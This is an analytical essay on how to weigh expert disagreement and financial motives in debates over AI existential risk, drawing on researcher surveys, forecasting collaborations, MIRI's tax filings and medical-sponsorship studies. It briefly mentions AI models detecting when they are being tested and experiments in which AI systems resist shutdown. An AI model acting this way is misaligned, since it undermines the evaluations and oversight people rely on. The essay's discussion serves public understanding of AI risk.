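If experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, any number of experts is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the first ten experts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and the next 1,570 together add only 1.4. An outsider learns more from people who formed their views in a separate community. If fifty experts come from each of two unconnected communities, and the correlation within each is 0.2, the hundred are equivalent to about 9.3 independent experts.

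The formula concerns experts' errors, not their opinions, so agreement alone is no reason to discount them. A hundred surveyors who measure the same field will give nearly the same answer because they are all nearly right. Measuring ρ would require comparing experts' answers with the truth on many similar questions, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. A listener has to guess ρ from how the experts came to their views.

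Many AI-risk advocates read the same essays by Yudkowsky and the same book by Bostrom, argue on the same forum and use the same thought experiments. If those writings contain a false assumption, for instance that a very capable system will pursue one fixed goal, hundreds of people will make the same mistake. An open letter with a thousand signatures from this community might therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent opinions.

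People who build AI also share a training and a culture. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, recalls a gathering of academics and futurists less than ten years earlier, where a woman's first question to the author was when the "intelligence explosion" would happen. The academics disliked such talk because earlier researchers had promised far too much, the field's reputation had collapsed during "AI winters", and the survivors had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. That caution was probably good for their science, but it gave a whole profession the same reason not to think about far more capable systems. The academics' shared dismissal of the subject may therefore have reflected no more independent judgments than the futurists' shared belief that the explosion would happen.

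### What surveys of AI researchers found

A survey can reach beyond the people who sign letters. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at the leading AI conferences about the future since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the 2024 round. Alexander uses it to show that researchers outside the big companies are worried too. He reports that more than half of the 1,580 put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from AI at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

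How many researchers reach that 10% mark depends on which version of the question they are asked. In the previous round, several versions included the phrase Alexander quotes, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave three versions to different groups among their own 2,778 respondents.

| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median | Mean |
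|---|---|---|
| from future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| from future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| from people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who read the version about control gave a median of 10%, twice the 5% from those who read the general version. Perhaps the wording brought a specific story to mind, which made disaster easier to imagine. Answers that can double with a change of wording are not firm estimates, so the 5% and the 10% are best treated as roughly the same answer.

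The means are much higher than the medians because a minority is very worried. On the first version, half the respondents said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Across all versions of the survey, including one about the long-run effects of human-level AI, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. The survey therefore supports both an advocate's claim that up to half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a sceptic's claim that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance.

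AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of 15%, or 2,778 of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked. If half of those who replied gave 10% or more, but worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as calm ones, the true share would be a third. If calm researchers were twice as likely to reply, it would be two thirds. Even a third is far too many to call the worry a fringe view, and that is the most useful thing the survey establishes. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because that question is outside most of these researchers' field.

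Other survey questions give a different impression of AI researchers' views. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries that included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threats were not what worried them most. This doesn't contradict Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud and disinformation, which she can already see happening.

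Experts also disagree about which dangers should take priority. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each kind. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities.

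Researchers seem closer to agreement on what to do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But someone might favour that whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 50%, or because they worry about unemployment, so their support is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

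### Do calm researchers know less?

Advocates often say that other researchers are calm because they have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out whether that is true. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, some personal contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship that supported his work. About 10% replied, giving him 111 respondents. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

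Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, because those help with almost any goal. Much of the case for AI risk depends on this idea, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates the ignorance he found.) The share who had never heard of a term or had only heard the name was a third for "the AI alignment problem" and 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

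Respondents who knew AI safety terms less well were also less worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

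The correlation is small, and with about a hundred respondents the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to about −0.4. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the same respondents, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for fitting a model to its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their work. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, a term most of them didn't know.

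Even if the correlation is real, it could arise because ignorance makes people calm or because worried people read about what worries them. People who think a danger is imaginary rarely learn the terms used to discuss it.

The correlation could also come almost entirely from the safety researchers, of whom Field had about ten. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. If the safety researchers also averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.1, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2, even with no link between familiarity and worry within either group. The result would then show only that AI safety researchers know the terms of AI safety and think it important.

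An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Afterwards people were slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not raise concern more than the article did. If ignorance were the main reason people were unworried, one might expect reading an explanation to worry them more. But only 87 people completed this part of the study, about 22 for each reading, and five minutes is too little time to learn a field. A better test would follow researchers through a full course on AI safety that they had not chosen to take.

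Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use this as Field uses the other result, and say that alarm comes from not understanding how AI works. Anyone who rejects that inference because safety researchers study different things should be equally careful about claiming that sceptics are calm because they haven't read enough.

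### Who joins which field

People choose their work partly by what they already believe. For example, 1,000 computer science students might all have seen the same evidence about AI, with 100 of them putting the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the other 900 putting it at 4%. If half of the worried students and 18 of the others go into safety research, and everyone else builds AI, the safety researchers' average estimate will be about 30% and the builders' about 6%, even if no one has seen any new evidence. The gap comes entirely from their choice of career, but an outsider who hears that people who study the danger think it five times as great will probably conclude that studying it reveals how bad it is. The builders' lower average is no better as evidence, because half of the worried students went into safety research instead.

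*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much a survey's result can depend on who answers it. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of a question from the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The changes to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also more likely than most to be worried about it.

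Selection does not sort people perfectly, because some people who worry about AI join AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, warned of a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The statement is evidence that some people who build AI are worried about it. However, the signatories also selected themselves, and signing did not commit them to any probability of extinction.

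The most informative experts are those whose views changed after they had chosen their field. Selection can explain why safety researchers are worried, since people who fear AI are more likely to enter the field, but it can't explain why Hinton and Bengio became worried after decades of building neural networks. A safety researcher who joined out of fear and later stopped worrying would be equally informative. The cases we hear about are still a selected group, because newspapers report changes of mind and ignore people whose views stay the same. It would therefore help to know how many people have moved in each direction, which none of these surveys measured.

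### What months of talking changed

If one side merely lacked information, enough discussion should bring the two sides to agree. The organisers of the forecasting tournament tested this the following year by recruiting 11 worried people and 11 sceptics for an "adversarial collaboration", in which they spent months exchanging arguments and looking for the questions on which they really disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

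These sceptics had heard the case for AI risk at length from people who believed it, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain why they stayed unworried. But most of the sceptics in the project were experienced forecasters, not AI researchers, so ignorance may still explain why a busy engineer who has never looked into the subject is unworried. The worried participants had also heard the sceptics' best arguments for not worrying.

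*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) helps explain why discussion had so little effect. The researchers used a set of language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and classified each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two people then checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and in 82% of the pairs the two actually contradicted each other. On AI's effect on jobs, only 37% of such pairs did.

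The two sides disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and seldom about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he points out that countermeasures have followed every earlier breakthrough. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a failure. They differ over how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a mistake, and neither could settle these questions by pointing to a present fact.

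Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Listeners therefore often have to guess at causal claims, the kind of premise that divides the two sides. The study covers only public statements by one host's guests, and what they said may differ from what convinced them. But the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes, not moral values.

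Honest people who start with different forecasts and causal beliefs can disagree for a long time. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the worried forecaster should move to 40% and the sceptic to 0.2%. To move the sceptic to 25%, the evidence would have to be about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and no argument about the far future is that strong. So a critic can't infer bias just because someone's estimate barely changed after months of discussion. The critic would need to show that the estimate changed less than the person's starting point and the new evidence required.

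### Is the split itself alarming?

The MIRI defender in the fundraising thread argued that nuclear physicists do not disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor. Experts on AI do disagree wildly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of doom from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Some of the spread comes from definitions, since one person may mean extinction and another a permanent loss of power, but differing definitions cannot explain the whole range.

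Physicists agree about reactors because they have a well-tested theory and have watched hundreds of reactors run. The spread of opinion among AI researchers is good evidence that nobody has a comparable theory or body of observations for systems more capable than people. It also shows that many of the researchers' estimates must be far from whatever figure the evidence supports, and that outsiders can't assume the people building AI have the risks under control.

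Disagreement among AI researchers doesn't show which of them are wrong. Without a tested theory, they would probably split much as they do now whether a careful reading of the evidence supported a 2% or a 60% chance of catastrophe, so the split gives a listener little reason to prefer one figure to the other. Learning of it should still shift the views of someone who dismissed the danger because he thought all experts did, or of someone who thought they all expected catastrophe.

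Averaging the two sides doesn't produce a reliable number either. The ordinary average of LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% is about 50%. Many forecasters prefer to multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives 24%. The choice of experts matters just as much. The median of the eleven well-known people listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is about 20%, using the midpoint of each range, while the median researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. People often become well known in this dispute for their striking views, so the list is probably the worse guide to what researchers think.

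The reactor comparison works better as advice about what to do. If five mountain guides say the ice on a lake will hold and five say it will break, a sensible walker goes round, because drowning is much worse than a long walk. She would do the same if only two of the ten had warned her, so she doesn't need to believe that the chance of drowning is exactly 50%. Regulators reason the same way when they refuse to let a reactor start until its designers have shown that it is safe. Counting experts can't settle whether AI companies should face that rule, because the answer depends partly on how much harm delay would do, including by holding up any medicines that AI would help develop.

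## What money, status and loyalty show

Experts disagree widely about AI, and each side may be tempted to explain the other's view by what its members stand to gain. An advocate may earn a living by warning about AI risk, and a sceptic may own shares in an AI company. Such facts are much easier to check than whether training gives an AI system dangerous goals, but they are also easy to misuse, because an interest can affect what people hear in several ways.

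### Four ways an interest can work

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof needs replacing. He may be lying for the money, knowing that the roof is sound. He may believe what he says because an unconscious bias towards what pays makes him look longer at cracked tiles than at good ones. He may be loyal to a group or to his own past statements. If he has taught apprentices for twenty years that such roofs never last, admitting that this one is fine would embarrass him and his old colleagues. Or an insurer may have recommended only the roofers in town who favour replacement. This roofer would say the same thing without the insurer's help, but the homeowner would never hear from the others.

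Each mechanism should leave a different sign in the dispute over AI:

| Mechanism | What an observer should find |
|---|---|
| Lying for gain | The speaker says something different in private, or acts as if the claim were false |
| Unconscious lean towards what pays | The speaker says the same in private, but the view shifts after a change of job or funding |
| Loyalty to a group or to past statements | The view survives a loss of money, and the speaker seldom criticises allies or retracts anything |
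| Funders choosing whom to support | Each person's view stays the same, but the mix of people with jobs and platforms follows the money |

These signs can mislead. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone but keeps building it seems to act against his stated belief, but he may think that a more careless rival would otherwise build it first. A researcher who becomes less worried about AI after joining a company may have learned something reassuring there.

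A critic should still say which mechanism she means, because evidence against one often doesn't rule out the others. If an advocate sounds as frightened in his private emails as in his speeches, he probably isn't lying, but he may still be biased or loyal, or his funder may support only people who share his views.

### The advocates' money and standing

Critics of AI-risk advocates usually start with Yudkowsky's salary. Forum commenters put it at $600,000 a year, and that of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at $235,000. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that the institute paid Yudkowsky $599,970 and Soares $236,614 in 2024, excluding benefits. If either man announced that AI was safe, most of MIRI's donors would presumably lose their reason to give.

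Earlier filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects, complicate the story.

| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Contributions to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $103,120 | $1.2 million |
| 2018 | $125,000 | $5.5 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $25.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $1.6 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $0.6 million |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, but he was nearly certain of doom by 2022 and had feared AI for two decades before that, so the large salary can't have caused the belief. Growing alarm didn't bring in growing donations either. In the three years after 2021, MIRI received about $3.4 million and spent $18.7 million, mostly from money it had already raised. In 2024 its contributions were slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay. High pay at MIRI also isn't limited to its spokespeople, since another employee earned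 $599,902 in 2021, more than three times Yudkowsky's pay that year.

The money could still keep an advocate from changing his mind, since someone who earns $600,000 a year for warning people has a strong reason not to notice that he was wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) will also need donors again before long. According to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, its net assets fell from $15.2 million to $12.4 million during that year. What remained would cover about two years of spending at the 2024 rate.

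Other advocates work for larger organisations. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, took in $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Much of the field's money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Grant-makers who already think AI is the greatest danger will tend to choose people who agree with them. The public will then hear from many salaried researchers who are worried and few who looked into the question and stopped worrying, even if all of them are honest. To measure this selection effect, someone would have to compare the applicants these funders accepted with those they rejected.

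Someone like Yudkowsky is probably under more pressure from his reputation and past work than from money. He has warned about AI for most of his adult life, many of his friends and admirers share his belief, and he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he concluded that the danger was small, he would lose his standing and most of his life's work. Advocates who earn nothing from the cause also face this pressure.

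### The builders' and sceptics' stakes

People who build AI can have far more money at stake. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Employees of AI companies often receive shares, whose value could fall sharply if governments halted the most advanced work. Even without shares, a researcher who has spent twenty years making neural networks more capable would find it painful to conclude that she had helped to endanger everyone.

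A sceptic with no money in AI can also have a reputation to protect. Pinker has argued since his widely read 2018 book that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology. An AI catastrophe would be strong evidence against this view, so he has a reason to read reassuring evidence generously, much as Yudkowsky has a reason to discount it.

The industry also spends money on politics. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from the social network X and identified dozens of accounts attacking advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged just after the resignation. Many of the accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to advocacy groups with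 industry backing, such as Leading the Future. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the administration also openly attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Critics quoted there call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern.

Johnston has an interest of his own, which is a good reason to look closely at his method. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for them to behave more responsibly. He chose accounts because they were attacking advocates, so he can show who the attackers were but not whether industry-linked accounts were unusually active compared with those on the other side. The surge is also weak evidence of coordination, because more than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts and critics would have answered them in the same week without coordinating.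 Johnston himself found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who regard talk of danger as industry hype.

The links he draws between accounts and backers are still useful because a reader can check each one. They show that some people who accuse advocates of running a paid campaign belong to a paid campaign themselves, though not that the accusation is false.

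### An accusation that turns round

In November 2025 the three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, published the essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book rests on parables and analogies, offers almost no evidence from real AI systems, and makes no predictions that could be tested before the catastrophe it forecasts.

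A reader on a forum for effective altruists called the arguments reasonable, but said he found it hard to read them in good faith when the founders' business depended on speeding AI up. Another commenter replied that this logic applied to the other side too, and brought up the salaries at MIRI. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were even more open to this suspicion, because the founders' technical skills would get them jobs in AI safety, while Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly sell their experience to anyone who wasn't afraid of AI.

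Other readers disputed this at length. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could presumably go back, and AI companies pay researchers at least as much as MIRI pays him. A founder of Mechanize might become a billionaire, which would bring in far more than $600,000. Another reader answered that extra money means less to people the more they have. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as is commonly assumed, a 1% chance of a hundredfold income is worth 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, while a certain doubling is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. By that measure, a reliable salary could tempt someone more than a small chance of a fortune.

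One reader recalled that a donor had asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky well so that he could afford to change his mind. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying he had received a single gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel freer to speak or change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice and kept his job. In 2001 he told its main backer that building AI as fast as possible might be dangerous, and in the early 2020s he gave up hope that technical work would succeed in time and turned to warning the public. These changes show that he can abandon a plan that donors have paid for. But in both cases he became more alarmed, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if he became less alarmed.

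One of the Mechanize founders defended Yudkowsky against the charge that he was motivated by money. The founder admitted that the charge was more plausible against himself, since he stood to gain far more, but said he had publicly argued against AI-risk claims since at least 2023, before he thought of starting a company. He also thought that friends influence people much more than income does. A reader replied that this only answered an accusation of lying, whereas motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and people will give up a lot to keep deceiving themselves.

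The commenter who had brought up MIRI's pay was arguing that a motive story is weak if anyone can reverse it so easily. He didn't believe that money had corrupted Yudkowsky. He is right that a listener can't use such a story to decide which side to believe. If paid advocates would sound alarmed and paid builders would sound calm whatever the truth was, their doing so is no evidence about the danger.

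The objection has limits. Opposing interests can differ in strength, and the exchange shows how hard they are to compare, since the answer depended on guesses about other jobs, future profits and the value of money. And if both sides are biased, a listener should give less weight to both rather than treat them as unbiased.

### Are extinction warnings a corporate plot?

AI companies sometimes warn that AI could kill everyone. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see these warnings partly as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Alexander describes two more theories in an October 2026 essay. One is that talk of extinction distracts newspapers from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The other, which he calls the most popular, is that the companies want rules so strict that only a few big firms could keep building AI.

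Alexander considers all these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

**Experts outside the companies worry too.** Alexander points to the survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, and to the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. Academics have no obvious reason to raise the share price of a company they don't work for, so this is good evidence that commercial motives didn't create the worry. It doesn't quite establish his stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no matching figure for company employees. It also leaves open whether companies exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold, as a burglar alarm firm may exaggerate a risk that also worries the police.

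**The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.** Alexander's main example is Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get rival developers to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

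This is the strongest part of the reply, because Amodei's fear came years before he had a product to sell, so he can't have invented it to sell one. But money could still have shaped what he later concluded from the fear, for instance that the world is safer if a careful company like his own stays in the lead. The evidence is also mainly about Amodei. Hedley's recollection suggests that his colleague Brockman had quite different priorities, so each leader's motives have to be judged separately. Anyone who accepts this defence for Amodei should also accept it for Yudkowsky, whose fears came before his salary, and for the Mechanize founder, who already had his doubts when he started his company.

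**The plots would be "incredibly dumb".** Events after Coxon's resignation give this some support. Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders had quoted the builders' own admissions of danger and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company that wanted only to impress customers would be taking a huge risk by talking this way. But this is the weakest of Alexander's reasons, since companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans, and seeking rules that burden smaller rivals isn't obviously foolish. Readers can test that theory separately by checking whether the rules a company supports would burden it more or less than its competitors.

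Together, the three reasons make it very unlikely that companies made up the danger, but some of what companies say about it may still be self-interested. A listener can believe that Amodei is sincerely afraid and still judge his company's support for a bill as they would any other firm's lobbying.

Advocates' financial ties to AI companies might also push them in the opposite direction. Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026) that humanists should lead the resistance to these companies, because effective altruists are too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI systems take over from people. The money gives him some grounds for concern. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36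 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings.

Some critics say that advocates' ties to the industry make them exaggerate the danger, while Williams says the ties make them too gentle with the companies. Both could be true of different people, but a critic who mentions the ties without saying which way they push has made a claim that no behaviour could refute, since he can call support for a ban hype for the funders and opposition to it an attempt to protect them. Williams's claim can be checked. If it is right, advocates whose funding depends on AI shares should be less willing than others to support measures that would sharply lower the shares' value.

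### What Coxon gave up

Profit is hardest to see as a motive in people who resign from AI companies. On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no "marketing stunt". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on *AI 2027*, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

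Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal. It is evidence of sincerity because people who don't mean what they say would seldom accept the loss. Suppose that in a given year one in 200 employees who believe AI may kill everyone resigns publicly and gives up shares, compared with one in 10,000 of those who don't believe it. Believers are then 50 times as likely to resign this way, so a listener who began at even odds should be 98% sure that a person who does so is sincere.

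The same act is much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Someone who is sincerely terrified will resign whether or not the fear is justified. Resignations are evidence of danger only if employees are more likely to become terrified when the danger is real. The share who resign, among everyone who saw the same evidence, is therefore more informative about the danger than how much any one of them gave up. A company with thousands of employees will probably have a few who are alarmed enough to leave even if the evidence is reassuring.

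What the person saw firsthand also matters. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. He did report from experience that AI models can now detect when people are testing them. He was forecasting, however, when he discussed whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, and giving up shares doesn't make anyone's forecasts more accurate.

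A sacrifice doesn't rule out loyalty either, since people often give up money for a group they believe in. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but objects that Coxon belonged to a network of effective altruists before he joined either company, and that this network helped him stage the resignation. Goertzel has spent his career trying to build human-level AI, so he has his own stake in how the public sees such warnings, but people can check whether Coxon had those ties. If he did, he wasn't an ordinary engineer frightened by the work itself. His alarm would then be less independent of other advocates' alarm than it first seemed, though that wouldn't show he was wrong.

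How much Coxon gave up is also uncertain. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If his warning leads to strict regulation, those shares will probably lose value, and he will have given up more. But if talk of extinction inflates AI companies' valuations, he stands to profit. He also gained an enormous audience and the admiration of people whose opinion he may value more than money.

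Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's salary gave him a reason to say the opposite, so financial interest can't easily explain his statement. Loyalty to MIRI might, because its filings list him as an employee from 2020 to 2022.

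### How far sponsorship shifts medical research

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how conclusions vary with funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains the usual method, which is to collect trials of similar treatments, divide them by who paid, and compare the outcomes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 such studies covering more than 8,000 trials. It gives results as risk ratios, where 1.34 means that something happened 1.34 times as often in industry-sponsored trials as in other trials.

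| What the trials had | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the treatment worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that matched the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Sound blinding (hiding who received which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The sponsored trials were no worse on the standard checks of method and were better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the industry influences trials in ways those checks don't detect. That influence may lie partly in how conclusions are drawn from results, since the two agreed less often in sponsored trials. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality, so the 1.34 is a rough figure.

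To turn it into a discount, suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials reach a favourable conclusion for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Overall, 50% of independent conclusions are favourable. A reader who sees one should be 80% confident that the drug works. With a risk ratio of 1.34, 67% of sponsored conclusions would be favourable. If sponsors test the same mix of drugs, they must be turning 34% of the unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones. Then

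- a drug that works gets a favourable conclusion with probability 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.868
- a drug that doesn't work gets one with probability 0.2 + 0.34 × 0.8 = 0.472

and the reader should be 0.868 / (0.868 + 0.472), or about 65%, confident. Across the confidence interval for the ratio, the answer runs from about 60% to 70%. So under these assumptions, a sponsor's money should cut the reader's confidence from 80% to 65%, which is well short of ignoring the trial. An unfavourable conclusion from a sponsored trial needs no discount at all, and should lower the reader's confidence to 20%, exactly as an independent one would. For the same reason, a listener shouldn't mark down Hubinger's statement on account of his salary.

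The discount depends heavily on the assumption that sponsors test the same mix of drugs. If companies distort nothing but choose better drugs to test, about 78% of their drugs must work to produce the same 67%, and a reader who sees a favourable conclusion should be 94% confident. The risk ratio alone can't distinguish distortion from better selection. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The ratio of 1.34 can't apply everywhere, because it would raise that 80% to an impossible 107%.

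The 15-point discount doesn't carry over to statements about AI risk. The medical figure comes from comparing sponsored trials with independent ones, across thousands of trials on similar questions where the sponsor's preferred answer was obvious. Warnings about AI are mostly forecasts and arguments, and researchers have no large set of them to sort by funding and compare. Almost everyone who studies the subject full time has an interest in it, and people disagree about which conclusions some of those interests favor. The medical evidence shows that money can shift the conclusions of competent people who follow the accepted methods, and that the shift can be moderate, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the shift for MIRI, Mechanize or Anthropic.

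Comparing results with conclusions is easier to apply to AI. When an AI company says its tests show a model is safe, or an advocate says an experiment shows AI systems resisting shutdown, a reader can compare the claim with what the test or experiment measured. If the claim differs from the results in a way that serves the speaker's interest, that is better evidence of bias than the speaker's salary.

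### When to check harder

A speaker's motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully when the listener is taking the claim on trust, the speaker would gain from one particular answer, and there is something to check. An AI company's statement that its unpublished tests found no danger meets all three conditions, so it makes sense to ask for outside evaluators. An advocacy group's fundraising appeal that describes an alarming experiment also meets them. The more a speaker stands to gain, the more evidence a listener should want before relying on their word.

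A critic who finds an advocate's motive and stops there is using it to avoid checking the advocate's claims. Critics often do this to one side only, so a useful test is whether they would discount an ally with the same salary or shares. Another is whether they can name a claim that the motive has distorted. If they can't, they have a suspicion but haven't yet found an error, and treating the suspicion as a refutation is a fallacy called Bulverism.

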